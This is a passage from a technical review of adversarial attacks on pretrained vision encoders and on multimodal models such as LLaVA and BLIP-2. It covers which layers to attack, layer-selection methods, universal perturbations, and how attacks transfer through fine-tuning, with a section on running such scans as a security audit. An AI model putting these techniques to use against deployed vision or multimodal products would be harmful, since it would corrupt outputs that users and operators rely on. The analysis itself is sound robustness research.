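$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

An image change $\delta$ moves the middle layer by $M_1\delta$ and the output by $M_2M_1\delta$. Suppose the budget allows any change of length 1.

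| Attacker's aim | Image change | Change at the middle layer | Change at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturb the middle layer most | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.3 |
| Disturb the output most | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |

An attacker targeting the middle layer chooses the first change, but the second half of the network then removes nine tenths of the disturbance. The other change disturbs the middle layer a third as much but moves the output almost seven times as far.

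The better choice depends on the target. Suppose another network has the same first half, but its second half multiplies the numbers by 1 and 0.5. The first change now moves the output by 3 and the second by only 0.5. The attack on the middle layer transfers better because the attack on the output relied on a strong response that the other network lacks.

Real networks are nonlinear, but for very small changes each layer behaves roughly like a matrix, called its Jacobian, which differs from image to image. At a budget of 10/255, this is only an approximation.

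The two conditions need not conflict. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues found that attacks with a lower ATCS also fooled the fine-tuned classifiers more often. But ATCS at the attacked layer measures only how far the surrogate's features move, which is the first condition. It does not measure the effect on later layers or on a target whose weights have changed.

### How disturbances grow and shrink with depth

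The most direct evidence on the second condition comes from research on making vision transformers faster. Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Later Is Better*, wanted to know at which layers a network can discard tokens with the least harm. They added random noise to the patch tokens of DeiT-Small, a 12-layer classifier, at one layer at a time. The noise in each token was a tenth as long as the token itself. They then measured the change in the final class token $z$, relative to its own length:

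$$A(\ell)=\frac{1}{0.1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert z_{\mathrm{noisy}}-z_{\mathrm{clean}}\rVert}{\lVert z_{\mathrm{clean}}\rVert}\right]$$

| Images | Noise added at layers 1 to 4 | Noise added at layers 9 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| With Gaussian noise | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| With fog | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| With JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Blurred | 0.74 | 0.20 |

On clean images, noise in the early layers changed the class token by about 6% of its length, and noise in the late layers changed it by 2.5%. Part of this gap comes from the measurement itself, because noise added to the patch tokens after layer 12 cannot reach the class token, so that layer scores zero. Without layer 12, the late average would be about 3.3%, still well below the early layers' 6%.

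Cha and colleagues explain the pattern with a product of Jacobians. A small disturbance $\delta_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ changes the output by approximately

$$J_{12}J_{11}\cdots J_{\ell+1}\,\delta_\ell$$

where $J_k$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$. A disturbance that starts one layer later passes through one fewer matrix. If the layers do not shrink disturbances on average, those that start earlier will end up larger.

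By the same reasoning, the first condition favors later layers. A change to the pixels passes through two layers before it reaches layer 2 and ten before it reaches layer 10, so it has more opportunity to grow by layer 10. Attacking a later layer therefore gives the change more layers to grow through before the attacked layer, but fewer after it. The best layer to attack depends on which effect is stronger.

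Every kind of image corruption tested increased the effect of noise in early layers and slightly reduced the effect of noise in late layers. Cha and colleagues suggest that self-attention responds less predictably to images unlike those in training, because a small change to one token can redirect the attention of all the others. Attacked images are also unusual, so they might have a similar effect, but the experiment did not include any.

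The experiment is strong evidence about random disturbances, since the researchers controlled where each one began. However, testing with random noise measures the average effect over all directions, while an attacker picks one. In the constructed example, random noise at the middle layer would survive quite well because some of it would point along the second direction, but the middle-layer attack would still fail.

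Attacks also seem to grow less evenly than this average suggests. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, compared clean and attacked images at every layer of several classifiers. They computed the squared change at each layer, divided it by the number of values there to get $d_k$, and then took the ratio between neighbouring layers:

$$r_k=\frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}$$

Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, the largest ratio made up an average of 70% of the sum of all the ratios. At least one ratio exceeded a limit set from harmless image changes in 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly altered images.

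The 70% figure exaggerates how much one step contributes, because the calculation adds the growth ratios even though growth multiplies from layer to layer. Suppose nine steps each double the squared change and a tenth multiplies it by 40. The tenth step accounts for 69% of the sum, but the other nine together multiply the squared change by 512. A large ratio may also mean only that the next layer's values are larger overall. The comparison with harmless changes avoids this second problem, so it is better evidence that attacks grow abruptly.

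Abrupt growth or shrinkage might explain why attacks on neighbouring layers can give very different results, as the class-token attacks on layers 4 and 5 of DINOv2 Small did. If the step between those layers strongly changes which directions matter, attacking one layer could produce a very different perturbation from attacking the other. Yun and colleagues did not study DINOv2, so this is only a possibility.

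### Small early changes can still matter

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) traced an attack through the layers of a supervised ViT-Base. They altered each of 500 images so that its final class token resembled that of a different image. In the first three layers, 80% to 100% of the patch tokens had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their clean versions. Clean and attacked features diverged gradually in layers 4 to 9 and sharply in layers 10 to 12.

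The attacker aimed at the final class token and had no reason to disturb the early layers more than necessary, so the small changes in those layers don't show that they resist attack. In the constructed example, the change that moves the output furthest has the smaller effect on the middle layer. The trajectory shows how one attack on the last layer develops, and an attack aimed at layer 1 could look very different.

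Islam and colleagues also looked at the parts of each layer separately. The attention and MLP outputs diverged more than the token values did after the layer added those outputs to them. This suggests that the path around each layer preserves some of the original image, even when the layer's own contribution changes a lot. The same path can also preserve a disturbance, so it does not always help the defender.

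To test whether the disturbed neurons cause the errors, the experiment reduced the activity of neurons that became important only in attacked images. The network then classified up to 77.8% of attacked images correctly. This is better causal evidence than the trajectory, although finding the neurons requires pairs of clean and attacked images. The result supports the idea that disturbances inside the network spread the damage to later layers, but it does not show which layer an attacker should choose.

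### Directions that a layer almost erases

Each linear map inside a transformer stretches some input directions and nearly erases others. To study the nearly erased directions, Ramanaik and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives the factor by which the matrix scales each one. They then measured how much of each token's squared length lay in the directions with the smallest factors.

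An attacker can benefit from pushing features in directions that the next map mostly erases, because doing so can remove information that would otherwise have got through. Suppose a map scales two directions by 0.1 and 2, and an attack turns a token from (0, 1) into (1, 0). The map's output changes from (0, 2) to (0.1, 0), so the original content is lost even though little of what the attacker added remains.

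When Ramanaik and colleagues attacked one layer at a time with an ordinary cosine loss, the tokens tended to move towards the weak directions anyway. Their own attack encourages this movement. Compared with the strongest competing attack, it cut the word overlap between a model's descriptions of the clean and attacked images by a further 30% to 98% on Qwen2.5-VL, up to 19% on LLaVA-1.5 and up to 3% on Gemma 3.

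Qwen2.5-VL also has the highest share of nearly erased directions, and Gemma 3 has the lowest. Ramanaik and colleagues take this as a sign that these directions make a model vulnerable, but this evidence is only a correlation across three models. The rankings by vulnerability and by share of nearly erased directions would match by chance one time in six, and the models differ in many other ways. The stronger attack is better evidence that the directions matter, but neither result explains why one layer is more vulnerable than another.

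### Angle and linearity

Huang and colleagues offered one of the few explanations that comes with experiments designed to test it. Their explanation concerns ILA, which uses an output-level adversarial example as a guide and pushes the features at a middle layer further in the same direction. They propose that two factors make later layers better and a third makes the last few worse.

The first is the angle between the guide and what they call the best transfer direction, the direction of the perturbation that fools the most networks within the budget. They estimated this direction with a perturbation that fooled all four of their test networks. In ResNet18, the angle between the guide and this perturbation was smaller in later layers, so the guide was more useful there.

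They then used the perturbation as the guide. ILA improved substantially in the early layers and only slightly in the late ones, which fits the explanation. The new guide had an unfair advantage because it already contained information about the test networks. That could explain why it worked better overall, but it doesn't as easily explain why it helped mainly in the early layers.

The second factor is how flat the decision boundary is. ILA keeps pushing in one direction, which works best if the boundary is flat and lies across that direction. A late layer has fewer nonlinear steps after it than an early one, so the boundary tends to look flatter from there.

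The third factor is that the surrogate becomes too linear to represent other networks well. At the last layer, its boundary is exactly flat. Other networks place their boundaries differently, and Huang and colleagues argue that the boundary most networks would agree on is more curved. To test this, they added three linear layers near the end of ResNet18, with and without nonlinear steps between them. The attack lost less of its strength in the late layers when the nonlinear steps were present. It also did worse in the earlier layers, which fits the second factor.

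If the explanation is right, an attacker who wants to fool the surrogate itself should choose a later layer than one who wants to fool other networks. The first and third factors matter only for transfer. The results on CIFAR-10, with the basic iterative attack as the guide, agree:

| Surrogate | Layers tested | Best layer for fooling the surrogate | Best layer for fooling the other three networks |
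|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 7 | 6th | 5th |
| SENet18 | 7 | 7th | 5th |
| DenseNet121 | 10 | 10th | 7th |
| GoogLeNet | 13 | 12th | 4th |

Attacking GoogLeNet's 10th layer was at most 1.3 points worse against the other networks than attacking its 4th, so the difference for GoogLeNet is smaller than it looks. Still, the order is the same for all four surrogates. It also resembles the trend among pretrained encoders, where attacking the last layer works best against heads on the same frozen encoder but tends to lose that advantage when the target uses a different encoder.

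These experiments date from 2019 and cover small convolutional classifiers. The explanation also fits attacks such as ATCS only loosely, because they have no guide whose angle could improve and no class boundary to approximate. The idea that the last layers contain more details specific to the surrogate probably still applies. The explanation does not account for MAE, whose fine-tuned copies were most vulnerable to attacks near the input.

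### The role of the pretraining objective

Zheng and colleagues propose a different explanation for MAE. They noticed that earlier attacks differed in which encoders they succeeded on. Ban and Dong's attack on shallow layers fooled fine-tuned classifiers on an average of 94.7% of images when they were built on MAE, but only 34.4% when built on AugReg and 23.0% when built on DINO. A Euclidean attack on layer 8 did worst on MAE.

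One conjecture is that MAE's shallow features are fundamental because the deeper layers gradually reconstruct the image from them. In AugReg and DINO, by contrast, pretraining groups the deep features of similar images together, so attacks on the middle or deep layers do more damage.

This explanation rests on a correlation across three encoders. Zheng and colleagues did not change the objective while keeping everything else the same, and MAE differs from the other encoders in more than its loss. For example, its encoder receives only a quarter of the patches during pretraining but all of them once deployed. Training on so few patches might alone make its early layers respond unusually.

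It is also unclear how much reconstruction the encoder does, because MAE has a separate decoder for that. Results from He et al. suggest that the encoder does more of it when the decoder is shallow. A useful test would be to pretrain two MAE encoders, one with a one-layer decoder and the other with an eight-layer decoder, and attack every layer of both encoders. If reconstruction inside the encoder causes the weakness, the vulnerable layers should differ between the two.

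Wu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against a simple version of the conjecture, in which reconstruction makes shallow layers the best place to attack in general. When they attacked MAE, which is trained by reconstruction, to fool unrelated classifiers, the results improved with depth up to the second-to-last layer, much as they did for DINO. The training objective may still affect which layers are easy to disturb, but whether a disturbance is useful evidently depends on the target.

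### Specialisation in the last layers

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop at the final layer to that layer fitting its training task too closely. They cite earlier findings that the last layers of transformers generalise less well, and that vision transformers keep positional information in every layer except the last. They argue that the layers before the final one contain richer features that other networks are more likely to share.

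Other research, including He and colleagues' tests of MAE decoders, supports the idea that late layers specialise, but these results concern how useful the features are for recognition. Wu and colleagues did not measure specialisation in their surrogates, so the link between specialisation and weaker transfer is also a correlation.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments on CLIP, the surrogate and targets all used encoders pretrained to match images with text. With a vision transformer as surrogate, attacking the middle layer worked better on every target than attacking the last layer. Specialisation in the pretraining task does not easily explain this, because an attack on the last layer should then have transferred well between models that shared the task. The last layer may be particular to one network as well as to one task. However, the targets' developers had also trained them for segmentation,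 which makes the comparison less clean.

A more specific reason for the weak last layer in some encoders may be that pretraining does not train its output patch tokens to be useful. The pretraining losses of CLIP's vision transformer, DINO and AugReg use only the final class token, and the patch tokens that leave layer 12 have no later layer in which to influence it. ATCS applied at layer 12 puts nearly all of the loss on these patch tokens. At layer 11, the patch tokens still affect the class token through one more round of attention.

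DINOv2 is different because its loss also trains the final patch tokens, and attacking those tokens worked very well. This result fits the idea, but the heads in that experiment were attached to the last layer, which is enough to explain it. The idea cannot explain why transfer also dropped at the last layer of MAE, where the patch tokens carry the information for reconstruction. An experiment could measure how much it matters whether the loss trains the patch tokens by attacking only the class token and then only the patch tokens at layer 12 of DINO and AugReg, and comparing both with layer 11.

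### The resistant middle layers of DINOv2

None of these explanations accounts for why attacks on the patch tokens of layers 5 to 7 of DINOv2 Small did less damage than attacks on layer 3 or layer 9. The random-noise experiment shows an almost steady decline with depth. Huang and colleagues' account predicts that attacks on a shared encoder keep getting stronger towards the output. The specialisation explanation applies only to the last layers.

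Pulfer and colleagues leave the explanation to future research. In their measurements, the patch-token attack on layer 6 changed the final class token less than the attack on layer 3 did. There are at least three possible reasons.

The attack may have been unable to move the features at layer 6 very far, or it may have moved them a long way in directions that the later layers suppress, as in the constructed example. Or the optimiser may have worked badly at that layer. Pulfer and colleagues used the same 50 steps and step size at every layer, but Zheng and colleagues found that different depths need different settings.

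One small clue is that attacking the class token at layer 6 did much less damage than attacking the patch tokens. The class token keeps collecting information from the patches in every later layer, so the network may repair it if the patches are mostly intact. But attacking the class token at layer 3 did severe damage, even though more layers remained to repair it. Perhaps an attack can't disturb the class token that early without also damaging the patches, which would reconcile the two results.

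Recording the cosine similarity at every layer during each attack would distinguish some of these possibilities. If the features at layer 6 barely move, the later layers are not the cause. If they move a long way, researchers could add a random disturbance of the same size directly at layer 6. If the random disturbance shrinks less in the later layers than the attack's does, the attack has moved the features in directions that those layers suppress. If both shrink by about the same amount, those layers suppress disturbances more generally.

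## Choosing which layers to attack without seeing the target

A layer scan finds the best layer by testing attacks on the target, which a real attacker often cannot do. An attacker without that access can choose layers by measuring something on the surrogate, or attack so many layers that the choice matters less. Researchers have tried both approaches, but they often tuned their methods on the same models they used for testing.

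### The latest peak in a disturbance graph

Huang and colleagues proposed a selection rule in 2019 for the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), which uses an output-level adversarial example $x'$ as a guide and strengthens its effect at one layer. Let $x''_\ell$ be the image that ILA produces when it attacks layer $\ell$. At every layer $k$ of the surrogate, they compare how far the two images move the features:

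$$D_\ell(k)=\frac{\lVert F_k(x''_\ell)-F_k(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert F_k(x')-F_k(x)\rVert_2}$$

A value of 3 means ILA moved the features at layer $k$ three times as far as the guide did. The attacker runs ILA once for each candidate layer and plots $D_\ell(k)$ across the network, which gives one curve per attacked layer. The attacker then chooses the latest layer whose curve still has a peak.

At a peak, the features could have moved much further than the guide moved them. Huang and colleagues argue that this happens where the flat decision boundary that ILA assumes differs from the surrogate's real one, since otherwise the original attack would already have found the larger change. They also prefer a late layer, because the guide points in a better direction there and the boundary is flatter, so they choose the latest peak as a compromise.

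They tested the rule on four convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with four attacks supplying the guide. This gave 48 combinations of guide, surrogate and target. In 37 of them, the chosen layer was the best of all the layers tested, and in nine others it was at most 1.3 points worse than the best. In the other two it was 3.1 and 7.3 points worse, and both had GoogLeNet as the surrogate and the Carlini–Wagner attack as the guide. All the scores for that attack are multiples of 1/96, so the 7.3-point gap may amount to only seven images.

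These results probably overstate how well the rule works, because Huang and colleagues tested it on the same four networks where they first noticed the pattern. They also read the peaks off a graph and do not define how high a peak must be. An attacker with a public encoder but no classification head would need to get the guide from another source, such as a feature attack, and Huang and colleagues did not test the rule with such a guide.

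### The Downstream Transfer Attack

The Downstream Transfer Attack, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, needs no guide or label. It chooses layers separately for each image, using average token cosine similarity (ATCS) on the pretrained encoder. For a 12-layer encoder, the procedure is:

1. Add random noise to the image, then lower ATCS at layer 1 with three steps of 0.05 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.
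2. If ATCS is now below 0.25, stop and use this image.
3. Otherwise, start again from fresh noise and lower the sum of ATCS over layers 4 to 12, with 20 steps of 0.02.
4. Rank those nine layers by the ATCS each has reached and select the lowest four. Start from fresh noise once more and attack these four together for another 20 steps.

Each step moves the pixels in the direction that reduces the loss, and the attacker clips the result to the limit of 10/255. The steps at layer 1 are about 13 grey levels, which is larger than the limit, so clipping shortens many of them.

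Zheng and colleagues begin with layer 1 because they expect low-level features to transfer more easily. They attack the later layers together because testing each one separately takes longer in deeper networks and could miss weaknesses that only a combination of layers reveals. They report that the joint attack ranks the layers much as separate attacks do, but give no figure for the agreement.

The method works only if low ATCS on the surrogate predicts errors in the target. That held on CIFAR-10, but for AugReg the layers with the lowest ATCS were not the best ones to attack across ten datasets.

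Varying the stopping threshold provides further evidence that the ATCS value at layer 1 helps to decide when to move on to later layers. At a threshold of 0, the attack almost never stops at layer 1, and at 1 it always does. Success was highest at 0.2, and the pattern was similar across datasets.

The benefit of ranking the later layers is less clear. Averaged over the ten datasets, the full procedure beat attacks on any fixed layer, but attacking all layers at once did about as well on DINO and AugReg. The procedure had a clear advantage only on MAE, whose early layers are the most vulnerable. The threshold may do little more than detect encoders like MAE, and that alone could explain most of the procedure's benefit.

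A fixed threshold could fail on a new encoder, because raw ATCS values are hard to compare between encoders. The procedure also never attacks layers 2 and 3 directly, although layer 3 was by far the most effective early layer in the scan of DINOv2 Small.

Even when ATCS is low, the chosen layer can be wrong for the target. On MAE, the procedure will often stop at layer 1, which suits fine-tuned copies, but later layers worked better against the unrelated classifiers that Wu and colleagues attacked. The attacker cannot use ATCS on the surrogate to determine which kind of target they face.

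### Every layer and every token

Hu and colleagues' attack, patch representation misalignment (PRM), removes the need to choose layers by disturbing every token at every layer of a CLIP encoder. In their tests, this did more damage than attacking the middle or last layer alone.

- Many downstream models rely on patch tokens more than on the class token, especially for segmentation and object detection, so attacking only the class token is not enough.
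- Damage at a middle layer may not reach the final decision. Some products connect CLIP to other components in complicated ways, such as using its features as a prompt for another foundation model.
- Some products take features from particular encoder layers and ignore the rest, and the attacker does not know which.
- The layers of one encoder may act like an ensemble of several models. Attacking an ensemble usually improves transfer because a perturbation that works on several models is less likely to depend on the details of one.

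The point about products that use particular layers is the most convincing for an attacker who knows nothing about the head. The ensemble explanation is harder to assess because Hu and colleagues did not separate it from the benefit of covering whichever layers the target uses. They could separate the two by attaching heads only to the last layer of a frozen encoder and comparing an attack on that layer with an attack on all layers.

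Even when the cosines are added with equal weights, the layers whose features respond most strongly to the pixels have the most influence, because each step follows the sign of the combined gradient. This could be one reason why attacking all layers worked poorly on MAE, if the later layers pulled the perturbation away from changes that would have damaged the early ones. Zheng and colleagues did not report the gradients, so this explanation is a guess.

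### Several spaced layers in attacks on vision-language models

Two attacks from 2026 use a few layers instead of one or all. Both are targeted attacks on models that combine an image encoder with a language model, and they try to make the model describe a picture the attacker has chosen. They therefore pull the features towards a target instead of pushing them away from their clean values.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, argue that matching only the surrogate's final vector fits the perturbation too closely to that surrogate. Their method, semantic-guided hierarchical alignment, starts from a target sentence. An image generator draws pictures of it, and the attacker keeps the five that CLIP rates closest to the sentence. At each selected layer $\ell$, the attack then minimises

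$$\lambda_{\mathrm{cls}}\left(1-\cos(c_\ell,\hat c_\ell)\right)+\lambda_{\mathrm{spa}}\left(1-\cos(\bar p_\ell,\hat p_\ell)\right)$$

Here $c_\ell$ is the attacked image's class token and $\bar p_\ell$ is the average of its patch tokens. $\hat c_\ell$ and $\hat p_\ell$ are the corresponding weighted averages over the five pictures. Averaging the patches means the objects need not be in the same places in both images. Another part of the loss matches the class token to the text encoder's features at the same depth.

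The table shows what each part added under a limit of 8/255 and 100 steps. Each score is the share of images whose description GPT-4 judged to match the target sentence.

| What the attack matches | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final vector to the sentence | 48.2% | 70.6% | 27.6% |
| Also final vector to the five pictures | 83.2% | 83.3% | 66.1% |
| Also image features at selected layers | 88.8% | 95.7% | 96.2% |
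| Also text features at selected layers | 89.4% | 94.7% | 96.4% |

Adding image features from selected layers raised attack success by 30 points on LLaVA but by less than 6 on UniDiffuser. Matching text features at those layers made almost no further difference. Some of the gain on LLaVA may come from patch tokens, which this step also introduces for the first time, rather than from the extra layers.

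Wang, Luo and colleagues tried several combinations of layers on UniDiffuser. Using several layers beat using one, and layers 7, 9 and 11 of the Base encoder did best. Spacing mattered, since a block of consecutive final layers did worse. They used similar positions in larger encoders, such as layers 14, 18 and 22 of Large, and these positions beat the alternatives they tried on BLIP-2 and LLaVA.

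However, UniDiffuser uses a CLIP Base encoder of the same design as the surrogate. The larger encoders for which they give layer choices also match the designs in BLIP-2 and LLaVA, so each surrogate may have been very close to the target's own encoder. All three models also appear in the main results. The evidence for choosing spaced, late layers is therefore stronger for targets with a familiar encoder than for those with an unknown one.

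PRAF-Attack, from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, chooses layers by comparing gradients. It uses five surrogates: three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and a small vision-language model called InternVL. The attacker computes $g$, the gradient of a loss that brings the final class tokens of all five closer to those of the target picture. For each layer $\ell$ of each surrogate $n$, the attacker also computes $g_{n,\ell}$, the gradient for matching the average patch token at that layer. The score is the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

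$$S(n,\ell)=\frac{g\cdot g_{n,\ell}}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{n,\ell}\rVert}$$

A high score means that similar pixel changes would help the attack at this layer and at the end of all five networks. The attack uses the layers ranked first, third and fifth. Skipping ranks is meant to avoid neighbouring layers that add little new information, although layers with adjacent ranks may not be adjacent in the network.

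The attack has three stages, each using a sharper version of the target image than the last, and the attacker chooses layers again at the start of each stage. But Wang, Ma and colleagues describe always computing the scores from the clean image and the full-resolution target, so the choice should stay the same unless random cropping changes it. When describing their experiments, they also give a different ranking method, based on the similarity of the clean and target images' features instead of their gradients.

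In a test on 100 image pairs, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 300 steps, removing layer selection cut average attack success across five models from 81.4% to 62.8%. The loss was 33 points on GPT-5.4 but only 4 on LLaVA. The reduced attack probably used no middle layers. If so, the result is strong evidence for using them, but little evidence about whether gradients are a good way to choose them.

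In a separate test on four open models, attacking the layers ranked 1, 3 and 5 worked better than attacking the top three or any other combination tried. The test did not include fixed, evenly spaced layers such as 7, 9 and 11, a comparison that would show whether using gradients to choose layers helps.

### What the choice costs

| Method | Work needed to choose layers | Full attack on one image | Choices tuned on target models |
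|---|---|---|---|
| Latest peak | one ILA run per layer, once per surrogate | 20 steps | the rule itself came from the test networks |
| Downstream Transfer Attack | 3 steps, or 23 if layer 1 resists | 3 or 43 steps, including the choice | threshold, number of layers and steps |
| PRM | none | 250 steps | none for the layers |
| SGHA-Attack | none once the layers are fixed | 100 steps, 6.6 seconds | layers and number of pictures |
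| PRAF-Attack | one gradient per candidate layer at each stage | 300 steps on five encoders, 109 seconds | ranks and share of patches |

Attacking extra layers adds little computation per step, because an encoder already computes its middle layers to reach the last one. PRAF-Attack takes only 3.9 seconds longer per image than the attack it builds on, which uses only final layers. SGHA-Attack takes more than twice as long as a simpler attack on the final vector, 6.6 seconds against 2.9, and that does not appear to include the time spent drawing the pictures. Stopping at layer 1 takes the least computation. Three steps through one layer of 12 need about a quarter as much as one step through the whole encoder.

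For an attacker with no access to the target, tuning is a bigger problem than computing time. Zheng and colleagues tuned their settings for the best results and acknowledge that the ideal threshold may vary in practice. The evidence that PRAF-Attack works on unseen models is stronger, because its layer ranks came from tests on open models and the attack also succeeded on commercial ones.

PRM attacks all layers, so it needs no such tuning and is the safest default when the head is unknown. Its clearest failure is on MAE, and checking for that with the first step of the Downstream Transfer Attack takes little compute. An attacker could try layer 1, stop if ATCS falls far enough, and otherwise attack all layers. Based on Zheng and colleagues' results for DINO and AugReg, this should do only slightly worse than ranking the later layers, though nobody seems to have tested the combination.

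### Running the scan as an audit

A company that has built a product on a public encoder can run the same scan and check the results on the product itself. The auditor should compute the perturbations on the public encoder, as an attacker would, and then test the finished product on the altered images. Computing them on the product's own weights would instead measure how well the product withstands an attacker who has stolen those weights.

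A basic scan attacks each layer in turn at a fixed budget, then all layers together. For a 12-layer encoder, 20 steps per layer is 240 steps per image, slightly fewer than one run of PRM. The auditor should try more than one step size, because attacks on early layers work better with a few large steps. The auditor should also attack the patch tokens and the class token separately. In DINOv2 Small, an audit that attacked only the class token of layer 6 would have missed nearly all of the danger to the classifier.

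Success rates should cover only images that the product got right before the attack. Random noise of the same size is a useful control, since a product that also fails on noise has a more general problem. For each attack, the auditor can also measure ATCS in the product's encoder at the layers its head uses. If ATCS is low in the public encoder but high in the product, fine-tuning has removed much of the disturbance. If it is low in both and the answers are still right, the head works despite the disturbance.

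Auditors should not assume that fine-tuning has made an encoder safe just because its features on clean images have changed. Zheng and colleagues compared the layer 8 features of pretrained encoders and their fine-tuned copies on the same images. The features were more alike for attacked images than for clean ones, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed the encoders' weaknesses less than their ordinary features.

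The auditor can also rank the layers by ATCS, using only the public encoder, and compare the ranking with the damage that attacking each layer does to the product. If the most damaging layer ranks low, an attacker who relies on ATCS will probably miss it, but one who attacks every layer may still find it. The worst result in the scan is therefore a better measure of the product's risk than the result at the layer a selection rule would pick. It is still only a lower limit, because a better loss or optimiser could do more damage at the same budget.

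## How attacks carry over to frozen, adapted and fully fine-tuned models

A developer who builds on a public encoder can leave its weights alone, add small trained parts to it, or retrain all of it. The more the developer changes, the less the encoder in the product resembles the attacker's copy of the original. In experiments, attacks consistently remain very effective in the first two cases, but results for full fine-tuning conflict. Zheng and colleagues report that fully fine-tuned classifiers got 93% of attacked images wrong, while Pulfer and colleagues found that a fully fine-tuned DINOv2 got 92% of attacked images right in one test.

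### Frozen encoders

The attacker's copy of a frozen encoder is exact. Image retrieval shows how much damage this allows, because a retrieval system directly compares the encoder's features for a query photograph with those for the photographs in a database. Pulfer and colleagues attacked DINOv2 encoders of four sizes at 40 dB and tested them on finding photographs of the same Oxford building. The scores are mean average precision before and after the attack.

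| DINOv2 encoder | Easy set | Medium set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 82.1 → 0.6 | 67.3 → 1.1 | 41.4 → 0.5 |
| Base | 85.7 → 1.6 | 71.7 → 2.0 | 49.4 → 0.8 |
| Large | 87.9 → 1.0 | 74.4 → 1.9 | 53.1 → 1.3 |
| Giant | 85.2 → 7.4 | 72.9 → 7.5 | 52.3 → 4.2 |

The Giant encoder was the most robust, but it still lost about nine tenths of its score. Pulfer and colleagues suggest that smaller models are easier to attack because their feature vectors are shorter (384 numbers in Small, 1,536 in Giant). The retrieval scores only partly support this, since Large did no better than Base on two of the three sets.

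They also varied the budget when they attacked the SigLIP encoder of PaliGemma, which captions images and answers questions about them.

| Budget | RMS change in grey levels | Caption score (CIDEr) | Questions with a number as the answer | Yes-or-no questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 131.4 | 72.5% | 95.9% | 76.9% |
| 45 dB | 1.4 | 33.0 | 50.6% | 83.4% | 53.4% |
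| 40 dB | 2.6 | 16.4 | 38.7% | 76.0% | 41.6% |
| 35 dB | 4.5 | 3.6 | 25.6% | 67.5% | 28.5% |

A change of only 1.4 grey levels cut the caption score by three quarters. Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right.

The attack also worked on Segment Anything, a model that outlines the object a user clicks on. In the examples shown, disturbing the encoder's patch tokens ruined the outlines, even though the attacker never ran the parts of the model that process the click and draw the outline.

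### How much fine-tuning changes each layer

Once a developer fine-tunes the encoder, the attacker has to guess which of its weaknesses will remain. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the parts of the encoder that change least. For each layer $k$, they compared the pretrained weights $\theta_k$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta'_k$:

$$\Delta_k=\lVert\theta'_k-\theta_k\rVert_F$$

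Ban and Dong measured how much each layer changes during fine-tuning by taking the square root of the sum of its squared weight changes. They did this for two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, pretrained with a self-supervised method called SimCLRv2, and for a Base vision transformer pretrained with MAE. In all three, later layers tended to change more. Ban and Dong's explanation is that early layers detect edges and textures, which are much the same in every set of photographs.

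The measurement is less convincing for the ResNets, whose later layers have more weights. If every weight changes by the same amount, a layer with four times as many weights has twice the $\Delta_k$. A vision transformer's layers are all the same size, so the MAE result is better evidence.

Another reason to expect early features to survive fine-tuning is that features at layer 1 depend only on the weights up to that layer, while those at layer 12 depend on the weights of all 12 layers. Even if fine-tuning changed every layer equally, the features at layer 1 would probably stay closest to the originals.

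The pattern of weight changes may not be universal. *Elytra* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that the input and output layers change most during fine-tuning, which contradicts Ban and Dong about the input layers. An attacker can't measure the changes in a private model, but could fine-tune the public encoder on similar data and measure them there.

### One pattern for every fine-tuned model

Ban and Dong used their finding to design the Low-Level Layer Lifting Attack (L4A). The attacker can compute its single universal pattern before anyone has fine-tuned the encoder. The attacker adds the pattern $\delta$ to batches of 16 ImageNet photographs and adjusts it to make the features at layer 1 as large as possible. No value in the pattern may exceed 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 13 grey levels.

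A pattern trained only on ImageNet may suit only images with similar brightness and contrast. The strongest version therefore also trains on random noise $n$, whose average brightness and spread vary from one sample to the next. It minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f^1(x+\delta)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f^1(n+\delta)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $f^1$ is the output of layer 1 and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the noise. Another version drops the noise and enlarges the features of layers 1 and 2 together.

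The next table gives the average error of classifiers fully fine-tuned on ten datasets, including cars, pets, food, textures and house numbers. MoCo is another self-supervised method. Two averages in Ban and Dong's main tables don't match the individual scores, so the values here are recalculated from those scores.

| Encoder | No attack | Best earlier attack | L4A, layer 1 | L4A, layers 1 and 2 | L4A, layer 1 with noise |
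|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLRv2, ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 69.3% | 71.2% | 72.6% | 77.8% |
| SimCLRv2, ResNet-101 | 12.7% | 59.3% | 66.9% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| MAE, ViT-Base | 12.3% | 77.7% | 94.0% | 94.4% | 95.3% |
| MoCo, ResNet-50 | – | 54.3% | 53.9% | 54.7% | 59.7% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | – | 89.1% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 93.6% |

On average, L4A with noise beat every earlier attack by 5 to 18 points. Brightening the images by 0.05 raised the error by less than a quarter of a point, so the damage depends on the pattern of the change, not just its size. Random noise of the same size would have been a stricter control.

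The results are probably somewhat optimistic. Ban and Dong tested each attack's pattern after 1,000, 5,000, 30,000 and 60,000 iterations and reported the best result, a choice that an attacker without access to the target could not make. They ran each experiment once. The averages also hide large differences between datasets, with success on ResNet-101 ranging from 11% to 95%. It is hard to tell which datasets had the low success rates, because two of the tables list the same ResNet-50 scores under different dataset names.

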